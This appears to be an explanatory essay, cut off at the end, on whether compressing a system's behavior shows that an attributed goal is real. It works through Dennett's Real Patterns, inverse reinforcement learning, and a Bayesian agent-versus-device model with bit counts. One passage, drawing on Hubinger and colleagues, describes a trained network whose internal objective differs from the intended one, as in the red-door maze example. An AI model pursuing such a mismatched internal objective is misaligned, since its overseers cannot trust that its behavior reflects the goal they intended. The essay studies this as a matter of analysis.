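# Predictive compression as a test of whether an attributed goal is real

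## Attributed goals, fitted objectives and description length

According to the compression criterion, a goal attributed to a system is real if and only if attributing it yields a shorter description of the system's behavior than is available without it. This claim in the philosophy of mind takes its measure of length from information theory, the mathematics of coding and communication. The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), which counted a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. Applying the criterion requires only a record of behavior, which makes it attractive but also contentious, because many people think that whether a system has a goal depends on what goes on inside it.

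A delivery robot might carry parcels around a town and end every day at the street corner where its charger stands. Someone who has watched it for a month could say it is trying to reach the charger. Saying it is trying to reach the corner would fit those observations equally well, because the charger has never stood anywhere else. An observer could distinguish the two descriptions only by moving the charger or by opening the robot and looking at how it works.

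The robot's policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that maps what it has observed to what it does. A table listing the probability of each turn in every situation would be a complete policy, even though it contains no goal. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an observer thinks the agent prefers. One that gives 1 to being at the charger and 0 to everything else expresses the first description of the robot, and one that gives 1 to being at the corner expresses the second. A function that assigns numbers to single steps of behavior is usually called a reward function. The best policy is then the one with the largest expected sum of rewards, normally with later rewards counting for less.

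Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In one common form of the method, an analyst proposes a reward function, computes how a nearly optimal agent with that reward would act, calculates the probability of the recorded actions under that policy, and adjusts the reward until the probability stops rising. The model must allow for error because real behavior contains slips, which would otherwise have a probability of zero. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. Recommendations derived from the function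 improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent, and their usefulness doesn't depend on whether anything like it exists in drivers' heads.

### Fitted and operative objectives

A fitted objective is the utility or reward function that best describes or predicts a system's observed behavior. An operative objective helps produce that behavior, so changing it inside the system would change what the system does.

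Suppose the robot's memory holds the identification signal of its charger, and its route planner steers toward the source of that signal. If an engineer enters a different charger's signal, the robot ends its day somewhere else, so reaching the charger is an operative objective. A second robot might instead hold the map coordinates of the corner. A third might have no planner, only a table that an engineer worked out beforehand, with one turn for every junction in town. Changing an entry in that table would change the robot's route, but no entry is an objective. As long as the charger stays put and the streets stay open, all three robots can leave the same record, and inverse reinforcement learning will return the same fitted objective for each.

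Ng and Russell had two uses in mind for their method. One was to let a machine acquire a skill from demonstrations, for which a fitted objective is enough. The other was to find out which reward function a natural system is optimizing. A good fit alone is not enough to identify this operative objective.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the same distinction for trained neural networks. Its "behavioral objective" is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, while its "mesa-objective" is the one a network actually uses when it searches internally among possible outputs or plans. The notion of an operative objective is somewhat wider, since an objective might help produce behavior without any search. In an example with the same structure as the robot's, an agent learns to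 navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would behave the same way in training, and would differ only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a fitted objective is very easy to construct. Arguably even a bottle cap has one, which scores 1 for whatever the cap does and 0 for anything else. In Rawat and Rust's probabilistic version, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the system takes it, and the fit is perfect for any system. So the existence of an objective that fits is no evidence of a goal. But these trivial objectives take about as much space to write down as the policy does. Ng and Russell had remarked, in a passage that Rawat and Rust quote, that a reward function is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior,"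 and the compression criterion turns that remark into a test.

### The physical and intentional stances

The test also rests on an idea from Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which asks how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, the opponent uses the laws of physics to trace the input energies through the machine's circuits until a move comes out, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out the best move given the rules, the position and the aim of checkmate, and expects that move. A design stance lies between the two and relies on knowing the program. Predicting the delivery robot from the physical stance requires data on motor currents, wheel friction and battery chemistry, while predicting it from the intentional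 stance requires a street map and a goal. The intentional prediction takes less work but is more fragile, because it fails when a wheel jams, which a physical prediction could foresee.

### Counting bits

Description length is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data given that model. Picking out one of eight equally likely events, each with probability 1/8, takes three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits. In general, an event to which a model gives probability p takes −log2 p bits. An event with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 takes about 3.32. Fractions of a bit make sense because a good code encodes a whole sequence at once, and its total length exceeds the sum of these values by less than one bit.

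Compressing data and predicting them are therefore closely related tasks. A model allows the data to be stated in few bits exactly when it gave high probability to what happened. So an analyst who adjusts a reward function to make the recorded actions as probable as possible is also minimizing the bits needed to state those actions, but is not counting the bits needed to state the reward function. A two-part code counts both. The sender transmits the model and then the data with the help of the model, for a total of L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis and D the data. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* presents minimizing this sum as the earliest and simplest form of the principle, which recommends the hypothesis that compresses the data most. If L(H) were left out, a sender could reduce the total to zero by putting all the data into the "model".

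Take 100 junctions at which the robot could turn only left or right, and suppose that sender and receiver both have the street map. Listing the turns one by one costs 100 bits. Now suppose that 90 of the 100 turns brought the robot nearer to the corner. Under a model that gives each such turn a probability of 90 percent, the cost of the turns is

90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.322 ≈ 46.9 bits,

plus the cost of the rule. The rule has to name a corner and a percentage. If the town has 1,000 corners, naming one takes about 10 bits, and choosing a whole percentage between 0 and 100 takes about 6.7. The total is 63.5 bits, a saving of more than a third. "Reach the charger" gives the same 46.9 bits for the turns as "reach the corner", so only the cost of stating the goal could separate the two.

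Many papers give such figures in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 46.9 bits are about 32.5 nats. The choice of unit does not affect which description is shorter.

The choice of code for the model can affect whether attributing a goal compresses the record. Suppose the record holds only 20 turns, 18 of them toward the corner. The turns take 9.4 bits and the rule 16.6, for a total of 26, while the plain list takes only 20, so attributing the goal does not help. But if sender and receiver had agreed in advance on a list of four likely corners, naming one would take only 2 bits, the total would fall to 18, and the same attribution would compress the record. Grünwald names this as the main weakness of the simple two-part code, since a hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. A theorem limits this effect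 by showing that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given sequence differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence. The constant is negligible for long records but can decide the outcome for short ones. For models with very many parameters, such as neural networks, the sender must also choose how precisely to state each parameter, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this choice affects the trade-off between the two parts.

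### Three versions of the criterion

The phrase "than is available without it" means that the description using the goal must be shorter than the best description that mentions no goal, not just shorter than the plain list. Suppose the robot made its 100 turns at only 20 different junctions, and its usual turn at each was the one toward the corner. A table of usual turns takes 20 bits, one per junction, and the same 10 exceptions bring the total to 73.6 bits. The description using the goal is still shorter, at 63.5 bits. If there were only 5 junctions, the total with the table would be 58.6 bits, and by the criterion the robot would not have the goal on that record.

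Statistics does not settle whether a shorter description shows that a goal is real. Grünwald lists as an advantage of minimum description length that it has a clear meaning whether or not any "true" model lies behind the data. A statistician can therefore prefer the goal hypothesis for its 63.5 bits without taking a view on what is inside the robot. Concluding that the goal is real requires a further premise, and the premises people add differ considerably in strength.

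On the weakest reading, compression is evidence for a goal. Behavior that a goal compresses well is more likely to come from a system with an operative objective, so a large saving in description length should raise an observer's confidence that the system has one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a Bayesian calculation that suits this use, because it gives the probability, from behavior alone, that a system is an agent and not a plain input-output device. Such evidence can mislead, so an observer who opens the third robot and finds only a table of turns should stop attributing the goal to it, however many bits the goal saved.

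On a stronger reading, compression is sufficient for a goal, so a system has any goal that compresses its behavior. The robot with the table therefore still has its goal after the inspection. This reading also allows goals that compress nothing. A robot with a planner, a stored charger signal and a seized motor produces no behavior worth describing, but one could hold that it still has the goal of reaching its charger.

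On the constitutive version, having a goal is nothing more than behaving in a way that the goal compresses, so there is no further fact for the behavior to be evidence of. This is a stronger claim than the "if and only if" in the criterion, because two distinct properties can always occur together. Dennett took both a cautious and a bold position on the parallel question about belief. In 1971 he wrote that his definition did not require such systems to "really have" beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them help to explain and predict what the systems do. A decade later, in *True Believers*, he held that being a true believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

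The constitutive version is the one at issue. Hardly anyone would deny that compression is some evidence of a goal, and a defender of the sufficient version can still say that having a goal consists in something else. The constitutive version rules that out, and it faces a problem that the evidential version avoids. On the evidential version, two observers who use different codes for the 20-turn record can start from different expectations and converge as they see further turns. On the constitutive version, they disagree about whether the robot has a goal at all, and neither is mistaken unless something singles out one code as the right one. The constitutive version also implies that if the three robots' records are the same, so are their goals, and that the stored signal, the coordinates and the table of turns are only different ways of having them.

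## Dennett's criterion: a pattern is real if it shortens the description

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett asked whether beliefs exist, and he meant his answer to cover desires and intentions too. He complained that philosophers allowed only two replies, that beliefs are real, like viruses, or that they are figments, like banshees. He wanted something in between and compared beliefs with centers of gravity. A center of gravity is a mathematical point that may even lie in empty space, as a ring's does, but engineers who know where it is can predict when a loaded truck will tip over.

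An abstract object can be exactly defined and still not be worth taking seriously. Dennett defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. This point is as well defined as any center of gravity, but it is worthless because knowing where it is improves no prediction. He thought centers of gravity deserve to be called real because they help scientists represent real forces. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, found this ambiguous. A concept may be useful in that predictions made with it succeed, or in that it matches something independent of the predictor, and only the second kind of usefulness would make Dennett a realist. To find something independent of the predictor, Dennett turned to information theory and to a case much simpler than belief.

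### Six frames of dots

Dennett printed six small pictures, frames A to F, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes a row of five black squares, a pattern he named bar code. He also added random noise to the printing, so some dots came out in the wrong color. The squares are almost perfect in frame D and still visible in frames A and C, which have 25 percent noise. Frame F has so much noise that nobody could see any squares.

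To decide whether the bar code is really there, Dennett asked how many bits a sender needs to transmit a frame. The crudest method is the bit map, which gives the color of every dot in turn and always takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if and only if the shortest program that prints it has about as many bits as the series itself. Dennett added that a series has a pattern if and only if it is not random. A pattern in some data is therefore real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it."

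For frame D he suggested a description that states the bar code and then lists the exceptions by number: dot 57, dot 88 and so on. Naming one dot out of 900 takes 9.8 bits, so this works well for a handful of exceptions and badly for many. A more efficient code goes through the dots in order and marks each as right or wrong, using very few bits for the more likely mark. If a share p of the dots is wrong, the average cost per dot is

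H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits.

| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list them by number | Bits with the efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

The sender also has to state the pattern itself, which might take 30 bits. A frame with 25 percent noise then takes about 760 bits, so the bar code is a real pattern in it. A sender who knew only how to list exceptions would have concluded the opposite, but the criterion doesn't require anyone to have found the shorter description. At 50 percent noise the total is 930 bits, and the pattern no longer shortens the description. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a similar test that the philosopher Tyler Millhouse ran with image files. Six images with rising levels of noise each took up 65 kilobytes before compression,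 and 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes after it.

A sender generally can't save bits by giving each frame a name and transmitting only the name, such as "F". Dennett points out that the system must be able to handle every possible frame. There are 2^900 of them, so a typical name would itself be 900 bits long. Patterns are also rare, because there are too few short descriptions to cover most frames. In any one code, fewer than one frame in a thousand can have a description that saves 11 bits or more.

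Compressibility also doesn't depend on what people notice. If frame B were rewritten in hexadecimal, where each symbol stands for four dots, readers would struggle to tell it from a random series, because blocks of four fit badly with a pattern that changes every ten dots. Dennett held that the pattern would still be there, and that creatures with other senses or interests might see at a glance what humans miss. Finding a shorter description proves that a pattern exists, but it is harder to prove that none does. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, points out that the length of the shortest description is not computable. A failed search for a shorter description therefore usually proves nothing.

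### The trouble with frame F

The program that printed frame F was still following the bar-code rule. On Dennett's account, however, the description that uses the bar code is slightly longer than the bit map, and he thought the phrase "indiscernible pattern" should sound self-contradictory. McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) turns this kind of case into an objection. Suppose a structure in the world causes one pattern in a set of data, and nothing causes a second pattern that also fits. An experimenter can change the other influences on the data, and so the noise, until the second pattern compresses the data better than the first. The structure still causes the first pattern, but the shortest description now uses the wrong one.

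The objection works best against the rule that only the most economical pattern is real, which Dennett did not adopt. Descriptions using either of McAllister's patterns could be shorter than the bit map, so both patterns could be real. But enough noise will make any pattern fail the test, as it did in frame F, and the amount of data also matters. At 40 percent noise, bar code saves about 26 bits on a 900-dot frame, less than the 30 bits needed to state it. On a 9,000-dot frame it saves about 260. So the same program with the same noise produces a real pattern in the large frame but not in the small one. This is expected if compression is only evidence of a pattern, but odd if compression is what makes the pattern real.

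Dennett notes in a footnote to *Real Patterns* that computers usually generate "random" numbers from a short formula, so the output is not random in Chaitin's sense. His own noise was pseudo-random, so a sender could transmit the printing program, the formula and its starting value, and the receiver could reproduce frame F dot for dot. That message might well be shorter than the 900-bit bitmap, and for a large enough frame it certainly would be. Taken literally, then, the definition implies that frame F has a real pattern and that the bar code is part of its short description. Dennett wanted patterns to be both independent of anyone's ability to describe them and at least candidates for recognition, but frame F suggests that these requirements can conflict.

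### Describing the noise, or leaving it out

People do not always want an exact copy. Dennett uses frame A to illustrate three attitudes to noise. Someone who needs every dot will say "bar code, with the following exceptions" and list them. If only the amount of noise matters, "bar code with 25 percent noise" is enough, and frames A and C then count as showing the same pattern. Someone who does not care about the noise can just say "bar code".

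Only the exact description can be fairly compared with the bit map. The statistical one is short because it doesn't specify which dots are wrong. About 2^725 different frames have the bar code with exactly 225 dots wrong, so the receiver would need another 725 bits to recover frame A. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, describe a method from algorithmic information theory that divides a description this way, into one part that specifies a set of similar objects and another that gives the actual object's position in the set.

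They do not think this method shows which patterns the data contain. If a dataset is compressible, it contains some pattern, but not necessarily the one an analyst has proposed. Most patterns that scientists study are also partial. Biologists have learned a good deal from CpG islands, stretches of DNA where one pair of chemical letters is unusually common, but knowing where the islands are is not enough to write out the genome. Goals are partial in the same way. The goal "reach the charger" favors some of a robot's turns over others but does not specify its speed.

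Dennett accepted that different people could pick out different patterns in the same data. In his example, two gamblers, Jones and Brown, bet on the color of the next dot. Jones uses the plain bar code and puts up with frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so his pattern is more complicated but fails only 5 percent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the bar code is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich, which would not happen if his pattern were an illusion.

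Suppose Jones is wrong 25 percent of the time and both bet at even odds. Jones then gains 50 cents on average for each dollar he stakes, and Brown gains 90. If Brown's calculations take so long that Jones can place two bets to each of his, Jones earns more. But over 900 dots Jones's errors take 730 bits to specify and Brown's take 258, so Brown has the shorter description if his pattern takes no more than 472 extra bits to state. Both patterns do better than chance, and Dennett counts both as real whichever gives the shorter description. The choice between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation a person has time for.

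Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than the bit map, but the compression criterion sets a higher bar for goals. Showing that the intentional stance picks out real patterns therefore does not by itself show that the goals it attributes meet the criterion, and Dennett's most famous example shows how large the difference can be.

### A chess computer in the Game of Life

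The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Time advances in ticks. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbors are on, the cell keeps its state at the next tick. If exactly three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off. This rule determines every change and every cell is visible, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the future perfectly.

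Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider consists of five "on" cells, and after four ticks the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict a great deal without working through each cell, though only with provisos such as "if nothing gets in the way". Mathematicians have shown that parts like these are enough, in principle, to build a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Dennett imagines such a machine, spread over a huge number of cells, playing chess against itself.

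An observer who didn't know what the machine was would see only shimmering dots, but one who knew how to read certain streams of gliders as chess moves could ignore the dots and adopt the intentional stance, as toward any other chess computer. Dennett calls the resulting compression "stupendous" because the observer can work out White's best move in their head instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations.

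To see whether this is compression in the sense of the dot frames, consider a grid of three trillion cells run for 300,000 ticks. A bit map listing every cell at every tick takes 9 × 10^17 bits. The Life rule takes 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's current state and its number of live neighbors, and the starting grid takes at most 3 × 10^12. A receiver can reconstruct the whole history from the rule and the starting grid without error, provided that nothing drifts in from outside. This physical description is about 300,000 times shorter than the bit map. Adding that the machine is trying to win cannot reduce the number of bits needed to correct errors, because there are no errors to correct.

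The machine contains many copies of a few parts, so a blueprint and the text of the chess program would describe the starting grid more briefly than a list of cells. But both belong to the design stance. Mentioning the goal would shorten the description further only if it made the program easier to state, for example because the program searches for moves that lead to checkmate.

Gładziejewski presents the Life example as a saving in bits, because tracking high-level objects gives a more concise description than encoding every cell at every step. That is right, but the comparison that matters for the compression criterion is with the Life rule and a starting grid, and tracking objects saves no bits compared with those.

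### Bits and effort

In this example, the intentional stance mainly saves computation. Running the rule on three trillion cells for 300,000 ticks takes 9 × 10^17 updates, or more than 28 years at a billion updates per second. A decent chess player can guess the move in a few minutes. The guess is less informative, since it concerns a move and not trillions of cells. It is also less reliable, because the program may play badly and, as Dennett notes, stray debris may break the machine before the game is over.

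A description can be measured by its length in bits or by the effort needed to use it, and it can do well on one measure and very badly on the other. The Life rule takes almost no space, but applying it takes years of work. A table with the best reply to every possible chess position would be quick to consult, but far too large for anyone to write down. James Ladyman and Don Ross changed the measure when they revised Dennett's definition in 2007. McAllister reports that their version compares encodings by "logical depth", which is roughly the time that a nearly shortest program takes to produce the data.

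How objective the criterion can be depends on whether it measures description length or computing effort. Whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on the observer, as Gładziejewski insists in his defense of real patterns, but the effort it saves depends on who is calculating. If having a goal were only a matter of saving the observer effort, the Life machine would have a goal for human observers but not for a being with unlimited computing power, which is hard to reconcile with any realism about goals.

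The intentional stance can also save bits if the data are moves instead of cells. With about 32 legal moves in a position, listing a move takes 5 bits, and a game of 80 moves takes 400. In a footnote, Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90 percent of the legal moves. If the actual move is always in the remaining tenth, that saves log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, per move. The game then takes 134 bits instead of 400, plus a few to state the aim. A physical description would save nothing here, because the starting grid alone could take three trillion bits.

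The goal's advantage over the text of the chess program is less secure. Suppose the program is 1,000 bytes long, or 8,000 bits. The goal gives a far shorter description of a single game. But the program predicts every move exactly, while a description based on the goal needs another 134 bits for each game, so after 60 games from different starting positions the program gives the shorter description. Whether attributing the goal shortens the description "available without it" therefore depends on whether the data are cells or moves and on how many games the observer has watched, even though the machine stays the same.

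### The cost of interpretation

Recording moves instead of cells requires a key that translates streams of gliders into moves such as "rook takes queen". Dennett mentions this key but does not count its length, and a sufficiently elaborate key could turn almost anything into a chess player. Suppose someone films the static on an untuned television and writes a table that assigns each of 80 successive pictures to a move from a famous game. The table translates the static into brilliant chess, but its 80 entries of 5 bits each take exactly as many bits as writing down the game, so all of the chess is in the table.

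Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 2021) proposes a criterion that takes the key into account. According to a summary by the Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was then a researcher, compressibility is not enough because it leaves out the interpretation that data often require. The more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. One of his examples is an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. They meant the experiment as a warning to neuroscientists, whose maps of brain activity also depend on a long chain of interpretation.

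In passages that Geometry Matters quotes, Millhouse says that a key is simple when the physical states that stand for the same state of the model resemble one another and differ from the states that stand for something else. The Life computer does well on this test because the same arrangement of gliders means "rook takes queen" every time, so a key of fixed length can translate a thousand games. The key for the television static needs another 400 bits for every new game. Millhouse's amendment therefore keeps Dennett's example and excludes the spurious example of the static, but it relies on how the system is built, which a record of chess moves would not show.

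Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) questions an earlier step in the argument. Information theorists have shown that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern. Dennett observed that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones, took them to be compressed versions of the fine-grained behavior, and concluded that they depend on patterns in it. Millhouse argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. The Life example illustrates a possible problem with Dennett's inference. The theorem is about descriptions from which the original data can be recovered, and no one can recover three trillion cells from "White will take the queen". A high-level description may be short simply because it leaves almost everything out, in which case its shortness does not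 prove that the cells contain a pattern.

Dennett has a good answer to part of this. As his gamblers show, he wanted the intentional stance to give predictions that are better than chance, not exact copies. If someone can predict the moves better than chance with a fixed and fairly short key, then the cells contain a regularity. A sender could compress the moves and then add whatever they leave open about the cells. The total would be shorter than the bit map by at least roughly the amount saved on the moves, minus the length of the key. Over enough games, that makes the pattern real by the original definition. But the saving is tiny compared with what the Life rule achieves, so this answer supports the claim that there is a pattern without showing that the goal belongs in the shortest description.

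Another answer is to stop using bits as the measure. In *Everett and Structure*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace formulates what he calls Dennett's criterion, under which whether a pattern is real depends on how useful the theories that include it are, especially how well they explain and how reliably they predict. To explain what tigers do, zoologists need to know that tigers are carnivorous and have certain strengths, but can otherwise ignore their internal makeup. Similarly, a chess player's way of predicting moves works for a machine made of gliders, a laptop and a human opponent, whereas the physical calculation would have to start again for each. Dennett had made a similar point in a passage that Engel quotes, about Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have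 had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real structure in the world.

Usefulness in this sense meets the worry about effort, since even a being with unlimited computing power could overlook such a structure. But it also changes the criterion. Explanatory power is not a number of bits, and people can disagree about it in ways that they cannot disagree about the length of a given message.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

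Wallace later gave the idea a more limited role. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), he holds that real patterns only partly explain how the objects of physics at different scales are related, and he looks for the rest of the explanation in mathematical structure.

Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, would keep the definition as it is. Andersen thinks critics who invent perverse examples that satisfy it have misunderstood its purpose, because a bare definition of a pattern should not decide which substantive cases count. This is a reasonable defense of patterns in general, but it does little to help someone who offers compression as the test of whether a goal is real, because that test is supposed to decide which cases count. Millhouse remains sympathetic to the project. He says in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview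 about a volume of essays on Dennett's paper, that information theory can help explain how people learn about reality from imperfect and idealized models.

### How real is a real pattern?

Dennett called his position mild realism and placed it in the middle of a range of five. At one end is Jerry Fodor's "industrial-strength" realism, on which beliefs are real only if the pattern also shows up as structures in the brain. Donald Davidson's realism is of regular strength. He thought that two equally good interpretations of a person could differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius, while Dennett thought they could make conflicting predictions. On the other side of Dennett, Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett replied that this leaves no way to distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, which has never made money for anyone who bet on its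 predictions. At the far end, Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett thought this possible but offered to bet against it, because a description that predicts more by tracking every neuron may be too cumbersome for anyone to use. He declined to say whether his own view was a kind of realism or a kind of instrumentalism, which treats beliefs as mere tools for prediction, because he thought the view was clearer than either label.

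## Comparing agent and device descriptions with Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues gave a procedure, which Dennett had not, for deciding when the intentional stance describes a system better than its rivals do. An observer watches a system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step, and compares two kinds of model. A device model maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent model assigns the system a utility function and treats the system as choosing, with some errors, the actions that maximize that function. The observer then uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

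Orseau and colleagues present the device model as a formal counterpart of the physical stance and set the design stance aside. Their devices arguably belong to the design stance, since a rule such as "turn right at a wall" describes how something works without referring to physics. The comparison is therefore between a goal and a fairly abstract mechanism.

### Two mixtures

The observer doesn't know in advance which device the system might be, so the device side of the comparison is a mixture, a weighted average of many device models. If device d has weight w(d), and the weights sum to 1, then

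P(record | device) = Σ w(d) × P(record | d).

Here the probability of a record means the probability of its outputs given its inputs. The mixture gives the record at least w(d) times the probability that d gives it, so the mixture's code length exceeds d's by at most −log2 w(d) bits. A two-part code would use that many bits to name d, so the mixture's code is never longer than the two-part code and is often slightly shorter.

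The agent side takes more work. The observer starts with a utility function and a model of the environment, which predicts what the system will observe after each action. From these the observer computes the value of each available action, meaning the expected sum of present and later utilities if the system acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent with error rate ε takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know the error rate either, the model averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If every step offers one best action and one other, and the system took the best action in k steps out of T, the average comes to

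1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Where several actions tie for best, the model divides the probability equally among them, and it treats the inferior actions in the same way. A constant utility function, for which every action is optimal, therefore predicts no better than a uniform guess.

For the delivery robot that made 90 of its 100 turns toward the corner, the formula gives log2 101 + log2 C(100, 90), or about 50.6 bits. The two-part code needed 53.6 bits for the turns and the percentage, because it specifies a single error rate even though nearby rates would encode the turns in almost as few bits. Finally, averaging over utility functions with weights w(u) completes the agent mixture.

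Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior probability of one half each. The halves cancel, leaving

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

Dividing this by the corresponding expression for "device" and taking logarithms gives

log2 [P(agent | record) / P(device | record)] = L(device) − L(agent),

where L(device) = −log2 P(record | device) is the number of bits the record takes under the device mixture, and L(agent) is the number it takes under the agent mixture. Each bit that the agent description saves doubles the odds that the system is an agent. An observer with unequal priors only adds a fixed number of bits to one side. This is the comparison that the compression criterion calls for, provided that the device mixture includes the best description that mentions no goal.

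Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had already applied Bayes' rule to goals in cellular automata such as the Game of Life. He wanted to formalize preference utilitarianism, the ethical view that everyone's preferences should be satisfied as far as possible. To do this, he had to define preferences in a physical world where nobody has labeled the agents. In his proposal, the probability of a utility function u given an arrangement of cells is proportional to P(arrangement | u) × P(u). The first factor is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximize u would pick that arrangement, and the second is higher for simpler utility functions. A utility function that almost any arrangement would serve, such as one that rewards rising entropy, gets little support from any one arrangement, because the chooser could have picked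 so many others.

Oesterheld uses the arrangement itself as his data, so he could assign different goals to the robot with a planner and the robot with a table of turns even if they always behaved alike. He has no device hypothesis and instead expects a meaningless arrangement to get a constant utility function. He wrote that "the structure itself is all there exists" and that people only imagine there is a real utility function for the calculation to uncover.

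### Four balloons and a table of reactions

Orseau and colleagues tried their model on a small maze in which a triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. Red, green, blue and magenta balloons stay in fixed places. The agent mixture contains four utility functions, one for each balloon, so naming a goal takes 2 bits. Each function gives 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 for everything else.

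A device in this maze responds only to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 contexts. With four possible moves in each, there are 4^24 (about 280 trillion) reaction tables, so specifying one takes 48 bits.

The device mixture doesn't need all 48 bits for every path, because contexts that never arise add nothing to the code length. It gives the first move in a new context a probability of 1/4, the first repetition of that move 2/5, the second 3/6, and so on. A triangle circling in open space for 25 steps would meet four contexts about six times each, for a total code length of about 18 nats. That is close to the score that Orseau and colleagues report for circling, whereas listing the 25 moves one by one takes 34.7 nats.

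Their scores are negative log likelihoods in nats, so a lower score means a shorter description. The last two columns follow from the scores.

| Path | Device | Agent | Bits saved by the shorter description | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 18.01 | 37.48 | 28.1 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 9.9 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Detour to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 16.6 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
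| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 36.7 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 3.6 | 12 to 1 for device |

For the straight path, the gap is 6.85 nats, or about 10 bits. With equal priors, this gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favor of the agent description. An observer who initially thought that only one such system in a thousand was an agent would end up at roughly even odds.

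On the detour, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, yet the odds for "agent" are about a hundred times higher than on the straight path. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. The posterior reflects how much evidence has accumulated, so a long, inefficient pursuit can score higher than a short, perfect one. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is meant to measure the strength of the pursuit instead.

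For the random path, listing the 100 moves takes 138.6 nats, which is less than either description needs, so neither compresses the record. The posterior probability of "device" is still 0.92, because the model includes only two classes and the device mixture happens to be the shorter description. A test for goals based on this model should therefore compare the agent score with the plain list as well as with the device score.

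Wall-following raises a different problem. Orseau and colleagues concede that an onlooker may be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls," but they think the behavior loses its appearance of agency once one has the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right." The rule may well be the better description. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the agent mixture had no chance to use it. It would probably have lost anyway. Next to a single wall, three moves avoid it equally well, and the goal would leave about 1.6 bits of each move open, while the rule predicts the exact move. (The paper prints 17.24 as the negative log posterior of "agent" on this path, which doesn't fit its own two scores. The table above uses the scores.)

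The larger limitation is that the experimenter dictates the triangle's path. The triangle has no planner or reaction table of its own, so it has no internal mechanism against which to check the posterior. The experiments are evidence that the model sorts simple paths sensibly, and Orseau and colleagues suggest checking it against human judgments. Testing whether a high score indicates an operative objective would require running the model on programs whose workings are known. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also point out that the only tests were in small gridworlds.

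### An agent that changes its goal

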